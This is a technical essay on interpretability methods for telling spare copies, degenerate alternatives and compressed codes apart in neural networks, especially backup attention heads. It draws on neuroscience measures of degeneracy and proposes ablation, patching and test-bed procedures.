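Averaging ablation results over prompts creates a similar problem. Suppose a model uses head A on half of its prompts and head B on the other half, and neither head can replace the other. Removing either head lowers average accuracy by 1/2, and removing both lowers it by 1. Removing either or both copies in the copy code does the same damage when the next layer averages the copies and x is 1. The difference is visible only on individual prompts, where removing head A does damage of 0 or 1, while removing one of the averaged copies always does damage of 1/2.

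Ozkirli and colleagues also distinguish degeneracy within an individual from degeneracy between individuals, such as people who use different strategies for the same memory task. Degeneracy between individuals does not give any of them a backup strategy. Likewise, if two models trained from different random starting points use different heads for a task, removing the heads each model uses could leave both unable to perform it.

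### A measure based on subsets

In 1999, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed a measure of degeneracy based on mutual information. For a system X of n units and an output O, it is

D = Σₖ [⟨MI(Xₖ;O)⟩ − (k/n) MI(X;O)]

where the sum runs from k = 1 to n, and ⟨MI(Xₖ;O)⟩ is the average mutual information between the output and a subset of k units. If each unit contributed an equal and separate share, k units would carry k/n of the total. The score is positive if smaller subsets carry more than this on average.

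Their measure of redundancy adds up the information from each unit alone and subtracts the information from the whole system:

R = Σⱼ MI(Xⱼ;O) − MI(X;O)

For two units, R has the same form as the co-information, and D is half of R, so the two measures cannot distinguish redundancy from degeneracy in a pair. On observed activations, D is 1 − 1/2 = +1/2 for the copy code and 0 − 1/2 = −1/2 for the parity code.

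But Tononi and colleagues calculate mutual information under perturbation, to measure the units' effects on the output. Kocaoglu and Alexander explain that the researcher adds uncorrelated random noise to the chosen subset and assumes the system has no variation of its own. For the small codes in the table, this means the chosen neurons take the values 0 and 1 at random and any others stay at 0.

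| Code and readout | Information from one neuron | Information from both | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, maximum | 1 | 0.811 | +0.594 |
| Copy, average | 1 | 1.5 | +0.25 |
| Copy, 1 if the average exceeds 3/4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.811 | −0.406 |
| Parity, exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |

The parity code now scores higher than the averaged copies. Changing either of its neurons changes the output, but neither neuron can replace the other.

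The score also depends on the resting value. If the other neuron stays at 1, the scores for the maximum and the threshold swap. When the readout is the maximum, the neuron at 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever happens to the other. Kocaoglu and Alexander say a system is highly degenerate if changing a subset does not affect its output, but the formula gives a score of −0.406 in this case.

With three units, D and R can differ, but still not in a way that identifies copies. Three copies of one random bit have D = 1 and R = 2 on observed activations. With the whole pattern as the target, the parity-check code of two random bits and their exclusive-or has R = 1 but the same degeneracy, D = 1, even though no two of its units carry the same information.

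Neither formula includes the units' weights or connections. A pair of heads with identical weights gets the same score as a pair with different weights if both pairs have the same statistical relationship to the output, so evidence that the parts differ in structure has to come from another source.

Kocaoglu and Alexander found further problems when they applied the measure to random networks of ten on-off nodes, connected by logical rules such as AND, OR and exclusive-or. Cutting connections raised the score, although a disconnected network should have less capacity to compensate for damage. They suspected that the cause was isolated nodes, whose activity never changed. When they gave every node a small chance of flipping at random, cutting connections lowered the score, as expected. Some individual networks had negative scores, which Kocaoglu and Alexander could not interpret biologically.

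The measure also becomes impractical for larger networks. A system of 100 on-off units has about 10³⁰ possible states, and estimating its entropy requires observing many of them repeatedly. In simulations with 100 nodes, the entropy estimates stopped rising once more than about 20 nodes were perturbed. Even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. *Shannon invariants* (2025) proposes averages that scale to more variables and describe how redundant and how vulnerable their information is. These averages avoid the full decomposition but do not compare the units' structures.

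### Lesions in more than one place

Early studies of brain damage encouraged researchers to match each region with one function. Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke, for instance, linked damage in specific regions to specific language problems. Degeneracy undermines this method because a function can survive the loss of a region that contributes to it.

Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued in 2002 that neuroscientists should take degeneracy into account when they interpret lesions. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020), which they co-authored, illustrates the problem using the example of lifting a cup. Someone who loses the use of one hand can still lift the cup with the other. Testing people with one injured hand would therefore suggest that neither hand is necessary, and only testing people with injuries to both would show that the task needs at least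 one.

Sajid and colleagues call the effect of two lesions superadditive if it is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Such an effect is a positive interaction in the removal formula. Researchers cannot choose which regions a stroke damages, so they may have few patients with the combination they need. In an artificial network, they can remove any combination of parts and then restore the network exactly.

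With many combinations, researchers need a way to summarise each unit's contribution. One method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, removes the units one after another and records the extra damage from each removal. A unit's Shapley value is its average extra damage over every possible order. For two units, the value for unit A is

φ(A) = ½ [D(A) + D(A,B) − D(B)]

where D is the damage from a removal, as in the interaction formula, not the degeneracy score. The results for the copy code when x is 1 are:

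| Readout | Damage from removing one neuron | Shapley value of each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 if the average exceeds 3/4, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value credits both neurons even when either one can be removed safely, which corrects the main error of single lesions. But it gives the same result whether one copy is enough or the network needs both, so a study that reports only Shapley values can't distinguish these cases. Comparing the Shapley value with the damage from a single lesion does distinguish them, because for two units the Shapley value equals that damage plus half the interaction.

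Calculating Shapley values exactly requires measuring the damage from removing every subset of units, but researchers can estimate the values by removing units in a random sample of orders. These estimates describe average contributions well, but researchers can still miss a rare group of units that can substitute for one another.

*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* uses lesions at several sites to measure how each unit's contribution changes over time. In toy examples and artificial neural networks, a unit's recorded activity did not reliably indicate its causal contribution, because later parts of the network transformed that activity. Joint lesions can correct conclusions drawn from activity alone, but the researcher still has to examine particular combinations of lesions to identify a spare unit.

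### Degeneracy in active inference

Sajid and colleagues define both degeneracy and redundancy differently. Their account uses active inference, a theory in which the brain explains its sensations by updating beliefs about their causes. If P is the belief before an observation and Q is the belief afterwards, then

redundancy = cost − degeneracy

Degeneracy is the entropy of Q, or how uncertain the brain remains about the cause. Redundancy is the KL divergence from P to Q, which measures how much the observation changed the brain's belief. Cost is the average of −log P under Q, and is high if the brain now believes in causes it previously considered unlikely.

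In the cup example, suppose the observer wants to infer which hand did the lifting. The amounts below are in bits:

| Belief in the right hand, before → after | Cost | Degeneracy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% → 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% → 100% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

If either hand could have lifted the cup and nothing indicates which did, degeneracy is at its maximum and redundancy is zero. Learning that it was the right hand reduces degeneracy to zero and raises redundancy to its maximum.

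Neither degeneracy nor redundancy measures the number of spare copies. Suppose an observer infers x from the copy code and initially considers the two values of x equally likely. One neuron is enough to determine x, so degeneracy is 0 and redundancy is 1 bit. Degeneracy and redundancy are the same whether the observer sees two neurons or a hundred.

The ambiguity of a compressed code, however, counts as degeneracy. In the triangle code with independent colours, the observer cannot distinguish all three colours from none, and these two cases together make up a quarter of inputs. The average degeneracy is therefore 0.25 bits, and the average redundancy is 2.75 bits.

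That 2.75 bits is also the mutual information between the colours and the neurons. Average redundancy in this sense equals mutual information whenever the observer's initial beliefs are accurate and the updating is exact. A network with low redundancy by this definition may simply carry little information about the causes.

So the claim that active inference minimises redundancy while maintaining degeneracy means that the brain reduces unnecessary complexity, not that it removes spare parts. Sajid and colleagues did simulate removing connections from a model that repeats heard words, and they hypothesised that removing connections the task did not need would improve it. But those connections were redundant because they added unnecessary complexity, not because another part could replace them.

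Sajid and colleagues add that neither property belongs to a particular region, since both depend on the brain's beliefs as a whole and on the current observation. Their definitions may be useful for comparing complete models of perception. The definition based on shared function is the relevant one for asking whether one attention head can replace another.

### Redundant and synergistic brain regions

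Cognitive neuroscientists also apply information decomposition to brain activity. Rebbin (2025) gives colour as an example of information that the two hemispheres process redundantly. The best-known study of the whole brain, by Luppi and colleagues in 2022, used functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers decomposed the information that pairs of regions carried over time and compared each region's ranks for synergy and redundancy, as the later study of attention heads did.

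Sensory and motor regions ranked as relatively redundant, and regions associated with complex cognition as relatively synergistic. The idea of a "synergistic core" in language models is based on this gradient.

A high redundancy rank does not mean that other regions can take over. The primary visual cortex is at the redundant end of the gradient, and its activity can be statistically similar to that of neighbouring regions, but damage to it causes blindness in the corresponding part of the visual field.

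### Are backup heads degenerate?

To decide whether a backup head is a copy of the primary head or a degenerate alternative, a researcher has to compare their weights, their inputs and their behaviour on other prompts.

One pair of weight matrices determines where an attention head attends, and another pair determines what it writes. Apart from bias terms, only the product of each pair affects the head's behaviour. Two equivalent heads could therefore look different when their separate matrices are compared, so it is fairer to compare the products.

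Even heads with the same products can behave differently in different layers, because the residual stream changes between layers. Patching the contributions of earlier heads to each head's input would show whether the primary and the backup depend on the same signals. In the indirect object identification task, for example, both might rely on the S-inhibition heads, or the backup might find the right name in another way.

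Whitacre's definition makes behaviour on other prompts the decisive comparison. The possible results are:

| Weights and inputs | Can each supply the feature? | Behaviour on other prompts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same | Yes | The same | Redundant in the biological sense |
| Different | Yes | Different | Degenerate |
| Different | Yes | The same on all prompts tested | Degenerate for Kocaoglu and Alexander, but not yet for Whitacre |
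| Same or different | No | Same or different | Not a spare for this feature |

A suppressing head belongs in the last row no matter how much its output changes after an ablation. Some documented backups may belong there too, since head 10.2, for example, attends equally to both names. Other backups sometimes move names in ordinary text without any ablation, but this is close to their role in the task and does not show that they also have a different role. To test for a different role, researchers would have to look for prompts where the backup matters and the primary head does not, or where the two write different things.

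Structural difference alone is a weak criterion of degeneracy for attention heads. Training rarely produces two heads with the same weights, so almost any pair with a shared function would count as degenerate. The behavioural comparison is also more useful, because it predicts which other abilities would get worse if someone removed the backup along with the primary head.

Whitacre's account suggests another test. In it, hypothetical agents can each do two kinds of task, but only one at a time. If demand for one task rises, an agent can switch to it and another agent can fill the gap, so spare capacity in one place can relieve a shortage elsewhere. An attention head has a similar constraint because its attention weights at each position add up to 1. If a backup attends more to a name after an ablation, it must attend less to other words. A researcher could therefore check whether recruiting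 the backup weakens its usual function, and whether a third head then makes up for the loss.

### Repair in one pass and recovery through learning

The comparison with the brain is limited because recovery from brain damage can involve lasting change. Bernard suggests that if a pyloric circuit lost one type of channel, it might adjust its other properties and return to the same rhythm. People can relearn a task after an injury, sometimes with a different strategy.

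Self-repair in a transformer happens within a single forward pass, the computation that turns one input into one output. The weights stay fixed, and the response disappears as soon as the researcher removes the ablation. Self-repair can therefore be evidence that an alternative was already available, whereas recovery after weeks of practice may depend on connections that did not exist before the injury.

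Fine-tuning a model after an ablation resembles recovery in the brain, and it creates the same ambiguity. If a capability returns, the training may have strengthened a hidden copy or taught the model the task again. To separate these explanations, a researcher can measure performance immediately after the ablation, then compare how quickly the model recovers with how quickly a similar model learns the capability for the first time. Faster recovery would suggest that something useful survived, though it might be only part of the original mechanism.

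### Flat directions in the loss landscape

Machine learning researchers also use "degeneracy" for a property of a network's weights. A loss landscape assigns a loss, or measure of error, to every setting of the weights. The landscape is degenerate at a setting if the weights can move in some direction without changing the loss. This resembles the original use in physics, where different quantum states are degenerate if they have the same energy.

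A network can have a flat direction without having a spare unit. If a neuron uses a ReLU, doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, even if the neuron is indispensable.

Copies can also create flat directions. Suppose the readout of the copy code is w₁n₁ + w₂n₂, where both neurons, n₁ and n₂, equal x. Any weights that add up to 1 then give the correct output. Moving weight from one neuron to the other leaves the loss unchanged but changes the effect of ablation. With weights of 1/2 each, removing either neuron halves the output. With weights of 1 and 0, removing the first neuron reduces the output to zero, and removing the second has no effect.

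Each pyloric model is a different setting of the same circuit, so the models are closer to this kind of degeneracy than to backup heads. Finding many settings that produce one behaviour does not show that any single setting contains two ways to produce it.

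## A sequence of tests for an unknown representation

Each method so far leaves some explanations open, so it helps to run them in an order where each test leaves fewer explanations for the next to distinguish. The order below combines methods from separate studies, and nobody has tried the whole sequence on a network with a known encoding.

### Seven tests in order

1. Choose the unit, the feature, the replacement value and the score before removing anything. All later results hold only for these choices.
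2. Remove each unit alone and record the effects on many features, including unrelated ones. Damage shows that the network depends on the unit under that replacement. A lack of damage shows only that the network can do without the unit while everything else is intact.
3. Remove suspected groups of units together. More-than-additive damage to one feature suggests that the units can cover for each other, although suppression and a score near its maximum can produce it too.
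4. Repeat the removals while holding possible backups at their intact outputs. Extra damage shows that those units were compensating. The units that read the feature have to stay free, because freezing them would hide the damage.
5. Patch in both directions, using at least two kinds of corrupted prompt. If either of two units can restore the behaviour, and neither feeds the other, they are probably copies.
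6. Count the features that a decoder can recover from each unit or group, and compare the count with the number of dimensions that its activations span. A higher count of features shows compression.
7. Use partial information decomposition (PID) only if a specific question remains, such as whether two indispensable units form a parity code or a chain.

Attention heads are a convenient unit for the first step, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that the components of attention layers in their language model typically spanned several heads. Deleting one head from such a model removes parts of several computations, which can look like compression.

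Reporting an interaction undivided is also safer than reporting it as a ratio, because dividing by a small expected effect can make a small interaction look large. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, divides each interaction by the expected effect, which is the sum of the separate effects. Its largest ratio, +0.678, comes from an interaction of only 0.122 and an expected effect of 0.180, so the study relies on the undivided values.

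The third step requires some idea of which units to group. One option is to remove a known circuit and search for another that does the same job. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models and found no compact backup for the circuits that represent whether something is alive. It did not rule out a backup that is spread over many connections or appears only on other data. The second search has to run with the first circuit switched off, not merely excluded from the list of candidates, because a backup may become active only when the first circuit stops working.

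### Two copies of the triangle code

Suppose a layer has four neurons. Neurons A1 and A2 hold the triangle code for red, green and blue, and neurons B1 and B2 hold a second copy. For each colour, the next layer takes the larger of the two copies' readouts. One colour is present at strength 1, and the score is the strength of that colour's readout. Ablating a neuron sets it to 0.

When green is present, each copy holds (−1/2, √3/2) and gives a readout of 1. Removing A2 lowers the first copy's readout to 1/4, but the second copy still gives 1, so the output doesn't change. Removing B2 as well leaves both copies at 1/4. The results for all the removals are:

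| Neurons removed | Damage to red | Damage to green | Damage to blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 and A2, or B1 and B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 and B1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A2 and B2 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| A1 and B2, or A2 and B1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second test makes all four neurons look unused, and the third test corrects this. Removing any single neuron does no damage, so the damage from removing a pair equals the pair's interaction. The interaction of +3/4 for green between A2 and B2 shows that each can compensate for the loss of the other. The second row shows that the network can lose either whole copy.

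In the fourth test, B1 and B2 keep the same values when A1 and A2 are missing, so freezing B1 and B2 changes nothing. They are therefore active copies rather than dormant backups.

The result of the fifth test depends on the corrupted input. Let the clean input be green, and let the score be the green readout minus the red one, with negative readouts set to 0. If the corrupted input has no colour, restoring copy A raises the score from 0 to 1, and corrupting copy A in the clean run has no effect, which is the usual result for copies. If the corrupted input is red, either patch leaves one copy encoding green and the other encoding red, so the score is 0, halfway between the clean score of 1 and the corrupted score of −1. Patching then has an effect of 1 in both directions and the interaction disappears, even though the network is the same. A unit that restores only half the margin when the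 corruption swaps two answers may therefore still be a full copy.

Removing A2 and B2 damages both green and blue, as expected if the two colours share neurons. But two copies of an uncompressed, rotated code would also lose strength in two features at once, so the sixth test is still necessary. The four activations span only two dimensions, because B1 and B2 repeat A1 and A2. There are three features in those two dimensions, a ratio of 1.5, so the code is both copied and compressed. Dividing by the four neurons instead would give 0.75 and wrongly suggest no compression. In a real network, noise that differs between the copies would make the activations span extra dimensions, so a researcher would have to count within each copy.

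PID adds nothing here, but it would if the next layer averaged the copies. Removing A2 would then do damage of 3/8 to green and removing both A2 and B2 would do 3/4, so the interaction would be 0, which is consistent with the two neurons being copies or making separate contributions. If exactly one colour is present and all three are equally likely, each copy carries 1.585 bits about which colour it is, and the two together also carry 1.585 bits. The co-information is therefore 1.585 bits, so every PID measure with non-negative atoms must classify all the information as redundant.

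### Patterns and explanations

Most patterns fit more than one explanation, so the last column of the table lists alternatives that would produce much the same results. In the table, "freeze" means removing the main unit and then holding possible backups at the outputs they had in the intact network.

| Explanation | Remove one unit | Remove the group | Freeze | Also fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active copies, one is enough | Little damage | More than additive | No change | Separate contributions with a score near its maximum |
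| Dormant backup | Little damage | More than additive | More damage | Suppression |
| Suppression | Less damage than the direct effect | More than additive, but no worse than losing the main unit | More damage | Dormant backup |
| Superposition without copies | Several features weaken | Any sign, depending on the score | No change | Rotated features, off-distribution damage |
| Parity-like code | Feature lost | No further damage | No change | A chain, copies that must agree |
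| Unused unit | No damage | No damage | No change | A copy, if the group leaves out another copy |
| Off-distribution damage | Many features weaken, depending on the replacement | Any sign | Unpredictable | Superposition |

Off-distribution damage comes from putting the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Changing the replacement value should alter this damage more than it alters the effect of losing a feature. Removing random units of the same kind should also cause off-distribution damage.

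The other ambiguous rows need more specific tests. Conditional co-ablation distinguishes backups from suppressors. Measuring the information in each unit alone distinguishes a parity code, where neither unit carries any, from copies that must agree, where each unit carries all of it. A unit that appears unused needs to be tested as part of a larger group.

Published labels can conflict with the table. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, the clearest interaction was in the model AlphaMed-8B. Removing a set of attention heads and a set of MLP units together had an effect 1.806 smaller than the sum of their separate effects, a shortfall of about 24%, which the paper calls redundancy. But the separate effects must add up to about 7.6, so removing at least one of the sets alone had a large effect. Removing a spare copy would have little effect.

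Similarly, *Gotta Catch them all* describes three heads as "mutually substitutable backup heads". Two of them are also the heads in their layer that affect sycophancy most when removed individually. This fits heads that work in a chain, or copies that must agree, at least as well as it fits backups.

### The cost of searching for groups

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. At the speed of the single ablations that Gong and colleagues timed on one GPU, searches would take roughly:

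| Model | Heads | Each head alone | Every pair | Every set of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 3 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 3 minutes | 26 hours | 1 year |

Testing every pair of heads is therefore feasible, even in a model with 8 billion parameters. Exhaustive testing takes too much compute for larger groups, and for smaller units such as neurons.

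If a researcher already knows the main units, conditional co-ablation takes less compute than testing pairs, but it is sensitive to mistakes in that starting set. When Gong and colleagues added one irrelevant head to the three name movers, the method's score for finding the known backups fell from 0.94 to 0.92. With four irrelevant heads, it fell to 0.74.

Without a starting set of heads, one can remove many heads at random and estimate each head's average effect. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used 300 evaluations to search all 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for those that matter most in mathematics. The paper estimates a separate effect for each head and does not model interactions between heads.

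Such a search can still find copies. Suppose two heads hold copies and either is enough. If each run removes a random half of the heads, the second copy is missing half the time, so removing the first causes an average damage of 0.5. If each run removes only 5% of the heads, the average is 0.05, which is easy to miss. Removing half the heads makes copies easier to find but also makes off-distribution damage more likely. In either case, average effects cannot show that the two heads are copies.

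*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) recovers interactions from random removals by fitting decision trees to the results. It used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs for inputs with n parts. For 144 heads, that would be about 2,100 to 8,300 runs, which is fewer than the number of pairs, and the method can also find larger groups. It assumes that when a large group interacts, smaller groups within it do too. Copies satisfy this assumption, but two heads that have to balance each other may not. Removing either one alone does harm while removing both does none, so each head's average effect is zero over random removals that take out half of the heads.

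Another shortcut is to group heads that are active on the same inputs, though such heads don't always work together. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) clustered heads by when they focused strongly on a single token, then removed a whole cluster. In two ordinary language models, removing the tested clusters did more damage than removing random sets of heads. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses different parts for different tokens, one cluster passed a statistical check, but removing it improved the model's predictions.

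How the units are grouped matters as much as how many groups there are. In the four-neuron example, clustering by activity would put A2 with B2, and removing that pair reveals the copies. Grouping by copy would put A1 with A2 and B1 with B2, and removing either group does nothing. Grouping heads by layer has the same weakness if the copies are in different layers. Aghilar and colleagues point out a related bias in their own method. A search that tries only some subsets can overestimate how unique a unit is, because it may never try the subset in which another unit makes that unit unnecessary.

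### Controls to look for

Four controls make a claim about copies or compression much more credible.

**Random sets from the same depth.** A random set should match the suspected group in size, type of component and layer. In OLMo 1B, removing five first-layer heads that Xu identified raised the loss by 1.85. Removing five random heads from the same layer raised it by 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69 across five such sets. Much of the damage could therefore come from losing any five heads in that layer. The intact model got only 1% of these examples right, so the test shows little about how the model does the task.

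Five random sets are too few for a reliable standard deviation. In Pythia 1B, removing one cluster raised the loss by 1.95 standard deviations more than removing the random sets did, but lowered the logit of the correct token by 52.5 standard deviations more. Xu attributes the gap to redundant pathways that partly restore the output. The gap could also arise if the random sets happened to have very similar effects on the logit, making the standard deviation small.

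A ranking method could also score well just by favouring late heads, because all eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small are in the last three layers. When Gong and colleagues ranked only the heads in those layers, conditional co-ablation still scored 0.909, compared with 0.691 for single ablation.

An ablation can be repeated with a second replacement value to check whether the result depends on the first. Gong and colleagues repeated their search with zeros, means, values from other prompts and random noise. Scores ranged from 0.941 to 0.974 for conditional co-ablation and from 0.603 to 0.753 for single ablation, so the choice of replacement mattered much more for single ablation.

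**Held-out prompts.** Researchers should choose the units on one set of prompts and test them on another. Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples to find each circuit and 200 others to measure the damage. They also found that two search methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A group of units that only one method finds may therefore reflect the method more than the task.

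**A network with a known code.** If a method cannot find copies or compression in a network built to contain them, there is little reason to believe its results on other networks.

### Test beds with planted codes

Chen and colleagues built a network with planted redundancy, using one layer and two attention heads that each always output 1. The next step computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the sum of the two outputs, so it acts as an OR gate. Under noising, a greedy search and a method that learns which connections to mask each found only one of the heads, and a gradient-based method found neither. Under denoising, all three methods found both heads.

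Gong and colleagues tested their score on simulated data with 100 dormant backups and 100 irrelevant units. Scores based on the intact state did no better than chance at telling them apart. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.90, but this ranged from 0.95 with little noise to 0.63 with more. The data simulated only effects on an output, so the test left out the complications of a real network, such as normalisation.

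Larger test beds plant a known circuit instead of known copies. *InterpBench* (2024) trains transformers to carry out a specified algorithm with a specified circuit, intended as a more realistic alternative to compiled Tracr models, whose weights are mostly zero. Such networks are hard to make. When *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 tasks to InterpBench, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the intended behaviour in 21 cases and another program took too long to compile, leaving eight usable tasks. A known circuit also does not show how the network's activations encode each feature.

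Superposition is easier to create deliberately in artificial activations than in a working network, as Bereska and colleagues found with their sorting and reversal models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations directly, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 present at a time. Three types of autoencoder explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A fourth type recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data.

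In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) add correlated features and hierarchies, in which some features occur only with others. They find that one type of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 known features to check whether standard benchmark scores track the recovery of those features. It measures both whether the directions match and whether the latents are active on the right inputs.

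*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tests a weight-decomposition method on three toy networks. One stores features in superposition, one computes more functions than it has neurons, and one spreads its representations across layers. The method recovers the known mechanisms with small errors.

None of these test beds has both copies and superposition deliberately built into the same network. Starting from the four-neuron example, a researcher could put copies of a larger compressed code into several attention heads, vary whether the next layer needs one copy or all of them, and make some copies dormant. Someone who did not know the design could then run the seven tests to see which of the built-in properties the tests reveal.
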